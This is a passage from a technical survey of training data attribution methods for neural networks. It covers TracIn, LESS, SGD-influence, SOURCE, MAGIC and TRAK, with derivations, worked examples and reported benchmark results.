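| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | | −0.065 | +0.046 |

If the scores are good, the number in the third column should be negative and the number in the fourth should be positive. Removing the examples that last-layer scores rated as harmful made the model worse.

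Yeh and colleagues attribute this to cancellation. Later layers contain features that many examples share, so almost every example has a large gradient there, but most of these gradients point in opposing directions and cancel out over training. The individual scores are then large even when the parameters hardly move. The problem was worst in the network's biases, constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases, but their gradients added up to more than those of all the other weights. Leaving the biases out of the scores nearly doubled the effect of removing the top-scoring examples, from 0.036 to 0.065.

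The word-embedding layer, which stores a vector for each word, had the least cancellation. On three text classification tasks, scores from this layer did 4 to 10 times better in removal tests than other methods' last-layer scores. A word's embedding has a gradient only if the word appears in the text, so only words shared by the training example and the query count. Even texts with no ordinary words in common share the markers for their start and end. The scores reflect more than word matching, because each gradient has passed back through the whole network and depends on the word's context. The models tested were all classifiers, and Yeh and colleagues caution that the problem with the last layer may not carry over to models that generate text.

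### Large gradients and few checkpoints

A dot product grows with the size of both gradients, so an example with a high loss can score strongly for many unrelated queries. When Pruthi and colleagues looked for the articles that had most hurt a text classifier on a biography of a Spanish president, they first had to filter out the misclassified articles. The remaining articles made more sense and included some about musicians who came from political families or had political careers.

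A single checkpoint with large gradients can also dominate the sum. The query's gradient tends to be largest early in training, when the parameters are still nearly random, and whenever the model's prediction conflicts with its final one. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) fixes this by scaling the gradients to the same length. On a network trained on both CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits, this increased the area under the precision–recall curve for ranking the relevant digits by up to 25 times.

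Normalising also discards information. In the two-step example, the 6 and the 2 would get identical scores, because both push the parameter towards 5 and differ only in the size of the push. Normalised scores also no longer add up to the fall in loss.

When TracIn uses fewer checkpoints, each one has more effect on the score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their interpretability survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that relying on selected checkpoints may make TracIn less accurate. Saving more checkpoints takes more storage, and each one requires another gradient for every training example.

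### LESS: choosing data for instruction tuning

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's update separately. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts TracIn to Adam and uses it to choose data for instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow instructions. Given a few examples of a target task, the method searches a large collection for the training examples most likely to lower the loss on that task.

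Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square. Leaving out some small corrections, an example with gradient $g$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\Gamma$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2}}$$

and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change. LESS replaces the training example's gradient with $\Gamma$ and leaves the query's gradient as it is.

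Adam's scaling can change which parameters contribute most to the dot product. Suppose one parameter's gradient is usually about 10 and another's about 0.1. A typical training example has the gradient (10, 0.1), and the query has (0.1, 1). In the plain dot product, the first parameter contributes 1 and the second 0.1. Adam scales the training gradient to about (1, 1), so the contributions become 0.1 and 1.

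Xia and colleagues also had to deal with length. An example's gradient is the average over the tokens in its response, and averaging many partly conflicting gradients gives a small result. Dot products therefore strongly favoured short responses, and models trained on the selected data did worse. LESS uses cosine similarity instead, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\sum_{i} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla L(q;\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big)$$

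LESS needs checkpoints from a training run before it has chosen the data to train on. It therefore first trains for four epochs on a random 5% of the collection, saving a checkpoint and Adam's averages after each epoch. It trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the frozen model. For Llama-2-7B, these contain 135 million parameters, under 2% of the model's 7 billion. A random projection then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Finally, LESS averages the query gradients within each subtask, gives every candidate its highest score on any subtask, and keeps the top 5%.

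Xia and colleagues chose from about 270,000 examples and tested the resulting models on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension in several languages (TydiQA) and difficult reasoning problems (BBH):

| Model | Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | All | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| | Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| | LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | All | 54.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
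| | Random 5% | 53.4 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| | LESS 5% | 54.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | All | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |
| | Random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| | LESS 5% | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full dataset in five. But on MMLU, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B did better with no instruction tuning, scoring 55.3 and 62.4 respectively.

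On Llama-2-7B, LESS also beat BM25, a standard word-matching formula, by 1.7 to 3.5 points. For one question in Bengali, BM25 selected other Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS selected an English example of answering a question from a passage.

The Adam correction accounts for only a small part of the gain. When the first stage used the whole collection, Llama-2-7B averaged 50.5 on the three tests with the Adam scores, 49.7 with scores based on plain gradients, and 46.0 with random data. Plain gradients scored slightly higher on TydiQA. The checkpoints mattered more. In the standard setup, the average was 47.8 with one checkpoint, 49.3 with four, and 46.2 without the first stage, which is hardly better than random.

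LESS adds up the effects of examples, as TracIn does, so it scores two duplicates as though training on both would help twice as much as training on one. Xia and colleagues state that their scores do not support counterfactual reasoning, and that a lower loss does not always mean better answers. Better test results therefore show that the scores are useful for choosing data, but not that any one selected example had the effect its score implies.

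### Later tests of LESS

Larger comparisons have been less favourable to LESS. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven tasks and trained Llama-2-7B on them. LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 40.9 for random selection and 42.2 for random selection balanced across sources. It did better than any other method on TydiQA and on school mathematics problems, but scored only 19.6 on programming, against 27.0 for random data.

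RDS+, which needs no gradients, had the best overall average, 46.4. It compares examples by the model's internal representations of them, averaged over the text with more weight on later tokens. Xia and colleagues had found a similar method worse than random selection, but they used only the last token's representation, so their result is evidence only against that version. Ivison and colleagues also wanted to select from the full collection of 5.8 million examples, but LESS needed too much compute to run on it. RDS+'s average rose to 50.5 when it selected from the full collection.

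In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the scores separately from the rule that uses them to pick examples. They ranked a collection by similarity to the target task, divided the ranking into ten bands, and trained a separate Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. When they ranked by LESS's gradients, loss on the target examples rose steadily from the most similar band to the least similar. Rankings from RDS+ and a standard text-embedding model showed little or no such trend. This is fairly direct evidence that LESS's scores predict loss, although the experiment measured the effect of training on a group of examples, not of removing one.

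Lower loss did not reliably produce better answers. On four of the five tasks, the embedding model's top band gave better test results than LESS's top band, despite a much higher loss. With larger selections, LESS's gradients did best on three of the five tasks, but random selection often matched them as the number of examples grew. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a different collection, RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat LESS.

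The original selection rule was part of the problem. It keeps the candidates with the highest score on any target example, so it can fill the selection with data that suits only a few of those examples. Taking the best remaining candidate for each target example in turn worked better, especially for small selections.

Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, found that the last layer may be enough for this purpose after all. The output layer's gradient for one token is the outer product of the layer's input and the error in the model's predicted probabilities. Both are available once the model has processed the text, so gradients don't have to be propagated back through the network. This cut the computation for extracting gradients by a factor of 9.7. Across 60 combinations of model, task and number of examples, the test results differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average.

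That is a modest result, because the average difference from random selection was only 2.6 points. Output-layer and full gradients also ranked individual examples differently. The groups they selected were more alike: after subtracting what they shared with the whole collection, their average gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for RDS+. Output-layer gradients may therefore be good enough for choosing thousands of training examples at once, but someone reading the top few to explain an output could see quite different texts depending on which layers the method used.

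## Following an example's effect through the rest of training

TracIn scores an example at the moment the model trains on it. Every later update starts from slightly different parameters than it would have without that example, and can shrink, redirect or amplify the difference.

In the two-step example, the parameter moved from 0 to 0.6 on the number 6, then to 0.74 on the number 2. TracIn gave the 6 a score of 3.0 for the query, the number 5. If we leave out the first step, the 2 moves the parameter from 0 to 0.2, and the query's loss ends at 11.52 instead of 9.07. The first step lowered the final loss by only 2.45. It made a difference of 0.6 to the parameter, but the second step reduced that difference to 0.54, because a step on the 2 moves the parameter more when it starts further from 2.

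### Multiplying by every later step

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) turned this idea into a general method called SGD-influence, named after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training procedure. The method compares the actual training run with an imaginary one that has the same starting parameters and batches but skips the gradient of example $z_i$ whenever it comes up.

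Let $\delta_t$ be the imaginary run's parameters minus the actual ones at step $t$. The two runs are identical until step $s$, when the model first trains on $z_i$. If the batch size is $b$, skipping the gradient leaves a difference of

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_s)$$

From then on, both runs train on the same examples but from different parameters, so their gradients differ. For a small $\delta_t$, the gradients differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. One more step therefore changes the difference to

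$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t \delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Each later step multiplies the difference by another such factor. Multiplying the final difference by the query's gradient gives the score:

$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla L(q;\theta_T)^{\top}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_s)$$

If the model trains on the example several times, the score is the sum of one such term for each use.

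The two-step example has one later step, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, so the only factor is 0.9. The query's gradient at the end of training is $0.74 - 5 = -4.26$, and the score of the 6 is $0.1 \times (-4.26) \times 0.9 \times (-6) = 2.30$. This is much closer to the true 2.45 than TracIn's 3.0. The remaining error of 0.15 comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line.

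In a direction with curvature $h$, each factor is $1 - \eta h$. Where the loss curves upwards, later training gradually erases the example's effect. With a factor of 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. In a flat direction the effect lasts until the end, and where the loss curves downwards it grows. TracIn implicitly sets every factor to 1, so it gives a change that later training undid the same credit as one that lasted.

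Hara and colleagues compute the scores by going through training in reverse. They start with the query's gradient, $u$. At each step they take the dot product of $u$ with the gradient of every example in the batch, which gives those examples' scores, and then replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. One backward pass scores the whole training set for one query, without writing out any Hessian. However, the method needs the parameters from every step. For GPT-2 small, each copy takes about half a gigabyte, so a run of 10,000 steps would need about 5 terabytes.

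Hara and colleagues tested the method on training sets of 200 examples, small enough to run the imaginary version of training for each one. The query was the average loss on a separate validation set. The table shows Kendall's τ between the estimated and actual effects, averaged over 100 repeats:

| Data | Model | SGD-influence | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 |
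| | Small network | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| | Small network | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| | Small network | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did best in every comparison, but the test favoured it because the actual effects came from runs with the same seed and batches, and most of the runs were short. Even for networks with only two layers of eight units, the correlations were much lower than for logistic regression. Hara and colleagues also proved a bound on the error for non-convex losses, but it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little for a long run.

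They also used the scores to clean the training data for larger image classifiers. Removing between 10 and 100 of the most harmful images significantly lowered the error rate on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Tracing back through only the last of the 20 epochs worked about as well as tracing through all of them, and needed far less storage. But when they retrained, they left the images out of only the last epoch, so the experiment doesn't show that the shortcut can predict the effect of leaving an image out from the start.

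### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

The largest model anyone had analysed with exact unrolling by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters, according to Bae, Lin and colleagues in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). Their method, SOURCE, replaces the thousands of separate steps with a few segments of training. Within each segment, it treats the learning rate, the average Hessian and the example's average gradient as constant.

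This makes it possible to add up the steps with a formula. In a segment of $K$ steps, an example from a dataset of $n$ contributes $\tfrac{\eta}{n}g$ per step on average, where $g$ is its gradient. The later steps of the segment then shrink each contribution, which gives a geometric series:

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^k g \;=\; \frac1n\big(I-(I-\eta H)^K\big)H^{-1}g \;\approx\; \frac1n\big(I-e^{-\eta K H}\big)H^{-1}g$$

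Each later segment multiplies the result by its own $e^{-\eta K H}$, the combined effect of its $K$ factors. Multiplying by the query's gradient and summing over the segments gives the score.

The formula behaves like an influence function in some directions and like TracIn in others. Where the curvature $h$ is high, the multiplier on the gradient is close to $1/h$, as in an influence function. Where the loss is nearly flat, it is close to $\eta K$, the learning rate times the number of steps. A damped inverse, $1/(h+\lambda)$, behaves in much the same way if $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. Here are the values for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1:

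| Curvature | Undamped inverse | SOURCE | Inverse with damping of 0.1 | Earlier effects that survive the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.9 | 99% |

Influence functions are therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. In this view, damping represents how little a limited amount of training can move the model in flat directions, so longer training or a higher learning rate calls for less damping.

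The last column matters when a model goes through several stages of training. A second stage erases the first stage's effects in directions where the loss curves sharply and keeps them where it is flat. Bao and colleagues' multi-stage influence function has a similar pattern, but the pattern's strength depends on a penalty they added afterwards. In SOURCE, the strength follows from the learning rate and length of the second stage.

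Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, covering early, middle and late training, and approximated the Hessians with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, because each checkpoint needs its own curvature estimate and training gradients. A version that averages the parameters within each segment takes only three times as much as EK-FAC influence functions. Neither version needs a record of when the model trained on each example.

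The tests of SOURCE covered regression, image and text tasks, with models of up to 120 million parameters. With one training run per method, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than influence functions, TracIn and TRAK on every task. With scores averaged over ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. All the methods were much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, where the noise from random seeds is large compared with the effect.

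SOURCE had a clearer advantage when training stopped early or happened in stages. In one experiment, networks trained for only three epochs on data with many wrong labels or values. TracIn did better than influence functions, the reverse of their usual order, and SOURCE did better than both. In another experiment, a network trained on digits rotated by four different angles and then on digits rotated by a fifth. SOURCE best predicted how removing images from the first stage would affect the final model. In these harder settings, SOURCE with one training run usually did better than the other methods did when averaged over ten runs.

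### Where the errors come from

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors of methods that follow training step by step into three kinds. Some come from using a formula that doesn't match how the model was trained. Others come from the approximation, mainly from treating each update as linear. The rest, which turned out to be minor, come from rounding and from small random differences in how processors carry out the same calculation.

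The largest mismatch was the optimiser. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Removing an example changes Adam's running averages of the gradients and the squared gradients, which carry the change into later updates even if the parameters have hardly moved. Adam also divides by a term based on the average of the squared gradients, so the change in the update is not proportional to the example's gradient.

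Their correction, AdamW-influence, removes the example's gradient from the batch and follows the resulting changes in the parameters and both averages together. To test it, they left one example out of a single training step, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and measured the change in loss. These are the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
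|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case and nearly doubled the correlation for GPT-2. But the correlations for Llama 3.2 1B, the largest model in the test, stayed low except at a very small learning rate, so the optimiser was not the only problem.

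Once the method accounted for the optimiser, almost all the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error depended mainly on the learning rate and on how much training was left. Larger steps take the model further from the point where the approximation holds, and the errors from each step accumulate over the rest of the run. On handwritten digits, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, even at the highest learning rate. It did much worse for batches from early in training.

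Deng and colleagues also estimated the error for each example without retraining. The estimate uses the size of the predicted parameter change and the curvature in that direction, added up over the later steps. On small image networks, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89.

These errors matter for choosing training data. LESS selects all its data before the main training run. Another method chooses data during training, by drawing a large batch of candidates at each step and keeping those that should most reduce the validation loss $K$ steps later. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's later effects but adds more approximation error. On two image networks and two Llama fine-tuning tasks, choosing data this way with $K$ between 2 and 10 matched or beat selection that used scores from a complete run. AdamW-influence selected better data than SGD-influence in all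 four settings.

The best number of steps to look ahead, $K$, depended on the learning rate. On handwritten digits, it was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Someone who changes the learning rate would therefore need to tune $K$ again.

### MAGIC: differentiating the whole run

We can also treat an entire training run as a single function and differentiate it exactly. Each training example gets a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, normally 1, and $f(w)$ is the query's loss at the end of training. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $w_i$ measures how the query's loss would change if the example counted for slightly more. Reversing its sign gives the influence score. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call this kind of derivative a metagradient because it is taken with respect to a choice made before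 training, such as an example's weight, a learning rate or another setting.

For plain gradient descent, this is the same quantity that Hara and colleagues compute in their backward pass. Storing every intermediate state is difficult, and for Adam each state includes the running averages as well as the parameters. An algorithm called REPLAY solves this by saving a few states and recreating the others as needed.

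For a run of 1,000 steps, REPLAY could first save every hundredth state. It then returns to step 900, repeats the last hundred steps and saves every tenth state. Next it returns to step 990, repeats the last ten steps, saves every state, and differentiates backwards through them. It deletes those states and does the same for steps 980 to 990, and so on back to the start. This method stores about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and takes about four times the computation of the original training. In general, splitting each stretch into $k$ parts means running the $T$ steps of training $1+\log_k T$ times.

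Recreating a state works only if the repeated steps give exactly the same result. The data order and every other random choice must therefore stay fixed, as single-model attribution also requires.

An exact derivative can still be useless, because a tiny change in the data weights can change the final model erratically, which makes the slope at one point a poor guide to what happens nearby. On standard training code, Engstrom and colleagues often got metagradients of plus or minus infinity. Useful scores require smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in the data weights should roughly double its effect.

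Engstrom and colleagues measure smoothness with three training runs. If $v$ is a direction in which to change the weights and $a$ is a small distance, they compute

$$\frac{\big|f(w+2av) - 2f(w+av) + f(w)\big|}{a^2}$$

which is zero if equal changes in the weights have equal effects. They then look for changes to the training procedure that make this number smaller. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler fix, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then omit the effects of any data that the model saw during those steps.

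MAGIC uses REPLAY to compute influence scores. When random sets containing 1% of the training data were removed, its predictions had an average LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The LDS was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions. TRAK and EK-FAC reached at most 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while the other two methods were off by at least a factor of ten.

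These scores are much higher than those of any method discussed so far, but the test was also different. The retrained models kept the seed and data order of the original, which removed the noise that lowers other LDS results. TRAK and EK-FAC do not use the data order, so they could not predict effects that depended on it. Removing only 1% of the data also keeps the model close to the point where the derivative applies. MAGIC's accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed as much as 20%.

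Even an exact derivative can greatly underestimate the effect of removing an example. In the earlier model with two parameters, only the second example teaches the second answer. If each step closes a tenth of the gap to the correct answer of 1, the second parameter reaches 0.65 after 10 steps. Without the example it would stay at 0, but the derivative predicts a fall of only 0.39. After 100 steps the parameter is almost exactly 1, and the predicted fall is only 0.0003.

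### A test on models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning is short and starts from a model that already works. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from random parameters. The models had 86 million or 152 million parameters, and their training data was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The queries were problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order of operations that never appeared in the training data.

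MAGIC failed on the whole training run of the smaller model. As the calculation moved backwards through 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate, a value of 1 takes about 20,000 steps to exceed the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold. In the end, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Limiting the size of the gradient during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but they were no longer exact derivatives. Their LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, and with only 12 retrained models for each seed, neither result was distinguishable from chance. Damping inside the optimiser didn't help either, because every setting strong enough to stabilise the scores also stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

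Short stretches of training gave very different results. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of the larger model, trained for another 100 steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. For each stretch, they retrained 48 times with a random 1% of the new data missing:

| Starting point | Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appeared | 0 | 0.99 |
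| As it appeared | 17 | 0.86 |
| As it developed | 89 | 0.99 |
| Once the model had mostly learned it | 174 | 0.99 |

On two of these stretches, gradient dot products from the starting checkpoint had LDSs of only 0.21 and 0.13. Following the later updates therefore made a large difference, even over 100 steps.

This worked only in a narrow range of settings. With 256 blocks of text per step, the smaller model's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. With 64 blocks per step, the batch size of the original training run, it was only 0.08. That test used more steps than the ones with larger batches, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. The larger model's successful 100-step stretches used 512 blocks per step, so they were new continuations under gentler conditions, not samples of the original run.

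The failures seem to depend at least as much on how smoothly a particular model trains as on how long it trains. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, and MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed.

The scores were also specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text again after changing the batch size, optimiser or damping, the rank correlation with the original scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. A ranking that is almost perfect for one run can therefore be useless for another, which is a serious limitation for anyone choosing data for a new model. Averaging over many seeds could help, as Ilyas and Engstrom suggest, but every seed needs its own training run and replays.

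Broader patterns did carry over between runs. When the skill first appeared, worked arithmetic examples and isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as expected in both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. The scores showed which kinds of data the model was sensitive to, but not whether each kind helped overall. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed whole categories and trained for eight more epochs. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after removing the same amount of data at random. Without the isolated facts, it solved 126.

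### Sharing replays between queries

MAGIC needs a separate replay for every query, and each replay takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is reasonable for explaining a single output, and for one CIFAR-10 query MAGIC was much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work for other queries. With MAGIC, 500 queries would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

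In September 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that share replays between queries. Both rely on differentiation being linear, so a replay that starts with a weighted sum of queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores.

To separate the queries again, the methods estimate each query's scores as the closest match they can build from the measured combinations. If two queries have scores of (4, 2) and (2, 4) on two training examples, a replay of their sum returns (6, 6). The closest multiple of this to either query is (3, 3), so one replay recovers what the queries have in common but not how they differ. Adding a second replay, of their difference, would recover both sets of scores exactly.

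Finding the closest match requires the dot product of each query's unknown scores with the measured combination of scores. One extra pass forwards through training provides all these dot products. The pass calculates how the final parameters would move if the data weights changed in proportion to the measured combination. Taking the dot product of that movement with each query's gradient then gives the required value for that query.

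MAGE and SPELL measure different combinations. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error in the scores, so it concentrates on queries with large gradients. SPELL is designed to maximise the average LDS, which weights every query equally, so it gives more weight to queries with small scores. The choice matters because scores vary greatly in size. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a quarter accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size of the scores.

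Chen and colleagues tested both methods with 500 queries on the CIFAR-10 classifier and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories for 256 steps. The table shows the LDS with 1% of the data removed. Random combinations use the same procedure with random weights on the queries.

| Replays | Method | CIFAR-10 | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.32 |
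| | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | Random combinations | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| | MAGE | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC, one replay per query | 0.91 | 1.00 |

SPELL did best among the methods that need less compute, but sharing replays loses a lot of accuracy. SPELL kept less than 40% of MAGIC's LDS with a tenth of the replays, and about half with a fifth. MAGE did no better than random combinations on LDS, but it was much better at recovering the scores. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for random combinations and 0.78 for SPELL.

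MAGE's low error comes mostly from the queries with the largest scores. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 replays, its LDS was 0.92 for the quarter of queries with the largest scores, as good as MAGIC's, but only 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest. SPELL's LDS was 0.76 and 0.59 for the same two quarters. A user can tell in advance how much the size of the scores varies across a set of queries, because the length of a query's gradient at the end of training had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the size of its scores on both tasks.

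## TRAK: reducing the network to a small regression on gradients

TRAK uses only finished models, whereas MAGIC follows one training run exactly and needs a new replay for every query. TRAK approximates each model by a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, then applies the leave-one-out formula that Pregibon used for logistic regression in 1981. To compute the scores, Park and colleagues linearise the model's output, compress the gradients, apply the formula, average over several models, and set the smallest scores to zero.

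### Linearising the output

A logistic regression multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds of one of two classes. A network with many classes produces many probabilities, so Park and colleagues keep only $p$, the probability of the correct class, and use its log-odds as the output to explain:

$$f(z;\theta) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Since $1+e^{-f} = 1/p$, the usual loss $-\log p$ equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression. Sorting images into a thousand classes becomes one problem with two outcomes, the correct class or any other. Comparing the classes pair by pair would produce about a million such problems.

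Log-odds also suit a method that adds up scores. When $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999, the log-odds rise by 2.4 and then by 2.3, while the loss falls by 0.095 and then by only 0.009, about a tenth as much. A positive TRAK score means that including the example raises the query's log-odds and lowers its loss.

For a language model, the output is the sum of the log-odds of the tokens the model has to predict. Vary and colleagues used this sum for GPT-2 small. The match with logistic regression is looser here, because the loss on a text depends on each token's log-odds, not only on their sum.

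The network's output is still a complicated function of its parameters. TRAK replaces it with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters $\theta^*$:

$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^*) + g(z)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad g(z) = \nabla f(z;\theta^*)$$

This is a linear model whose inputs are the entries of $g(z)$, so the training loss becomes that of a logistic regression with one input per parameter. The dot product $g(z_i)\cdot g(z_j)$ measures how much a step that raises the output on $z_i$ also raises it on $z_j$. The table of these dot products, computed after training, is the "after kernel" in TRAK's full name, Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel.

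The approximation assumes that the gradients would stay the same if the training data changed. This assumption is more plausible late in training, when a network's features have settled, than early on, when they change quickly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that TRAK does not model the early phase, and suggest that this may explain some of its remaining error.

### Compressing the gradients

A regression with one input per parameter is still far too large. As *DsDm* (2024), a method that uses TRAK to select training data, points out, the formula would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ columns, which gives a vector of only $k$ numbers:

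$$\phi(z) = P^{\top} g(z)$$

In Park and colleagues' experiments, $k$ was usually between 1,000 and 20,000.

This works because random projection preserves dot products on average. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Projecting both onto the random direction (1, 1) gives 3 and 4, with a product of 12. Projecting them onto (1, −1) gives −1 and 2, with a product of −2. The other two directions with entries of 1 or −1 give the same two products, so the average over all four is exactly 5. A single direction gives a very noisy estimate, but averaging over many independent ones brings it close to the true value. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) shows that the number of directions needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors and does not depend on how many entries each vector has.

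The matrix $P$ is too large to store. For a model with 300 million parameters and $k = 1{,}024$, it would take up more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues' program generates the random entries as needed instead of saving them.

Another solution is to treat each layer's gradient as a table, as K-FAC does. Sindlinger and colleagues compress the table's rows and columns with two separate random matrices. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, reducing each side to 64 gives a vector of 4,096 numbers. The two matrices have 1.3 million entries in total, whereas an ordinary projection to the same length would need 275 billion. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method needs longer vectors for the same accuracy. In their analysis, halving the error takes about 16 times as many numbers, compared with 4 times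 for an ordinary projection.

### The score from one model

Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the projected training gradients $\phi_i$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class of example $z_i$. Pregibon's formula estimates how much including $z_i$ raises the query's log-odds:

$$\frac{\phi(q)^{\top}\big(\Phi^{\top} R\,\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-h_i}$$

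Here $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $h_i$ is the example's leverage. TRAK leaves out both $R$ and the denominator:

$$\phi(q)^{\top}\big(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

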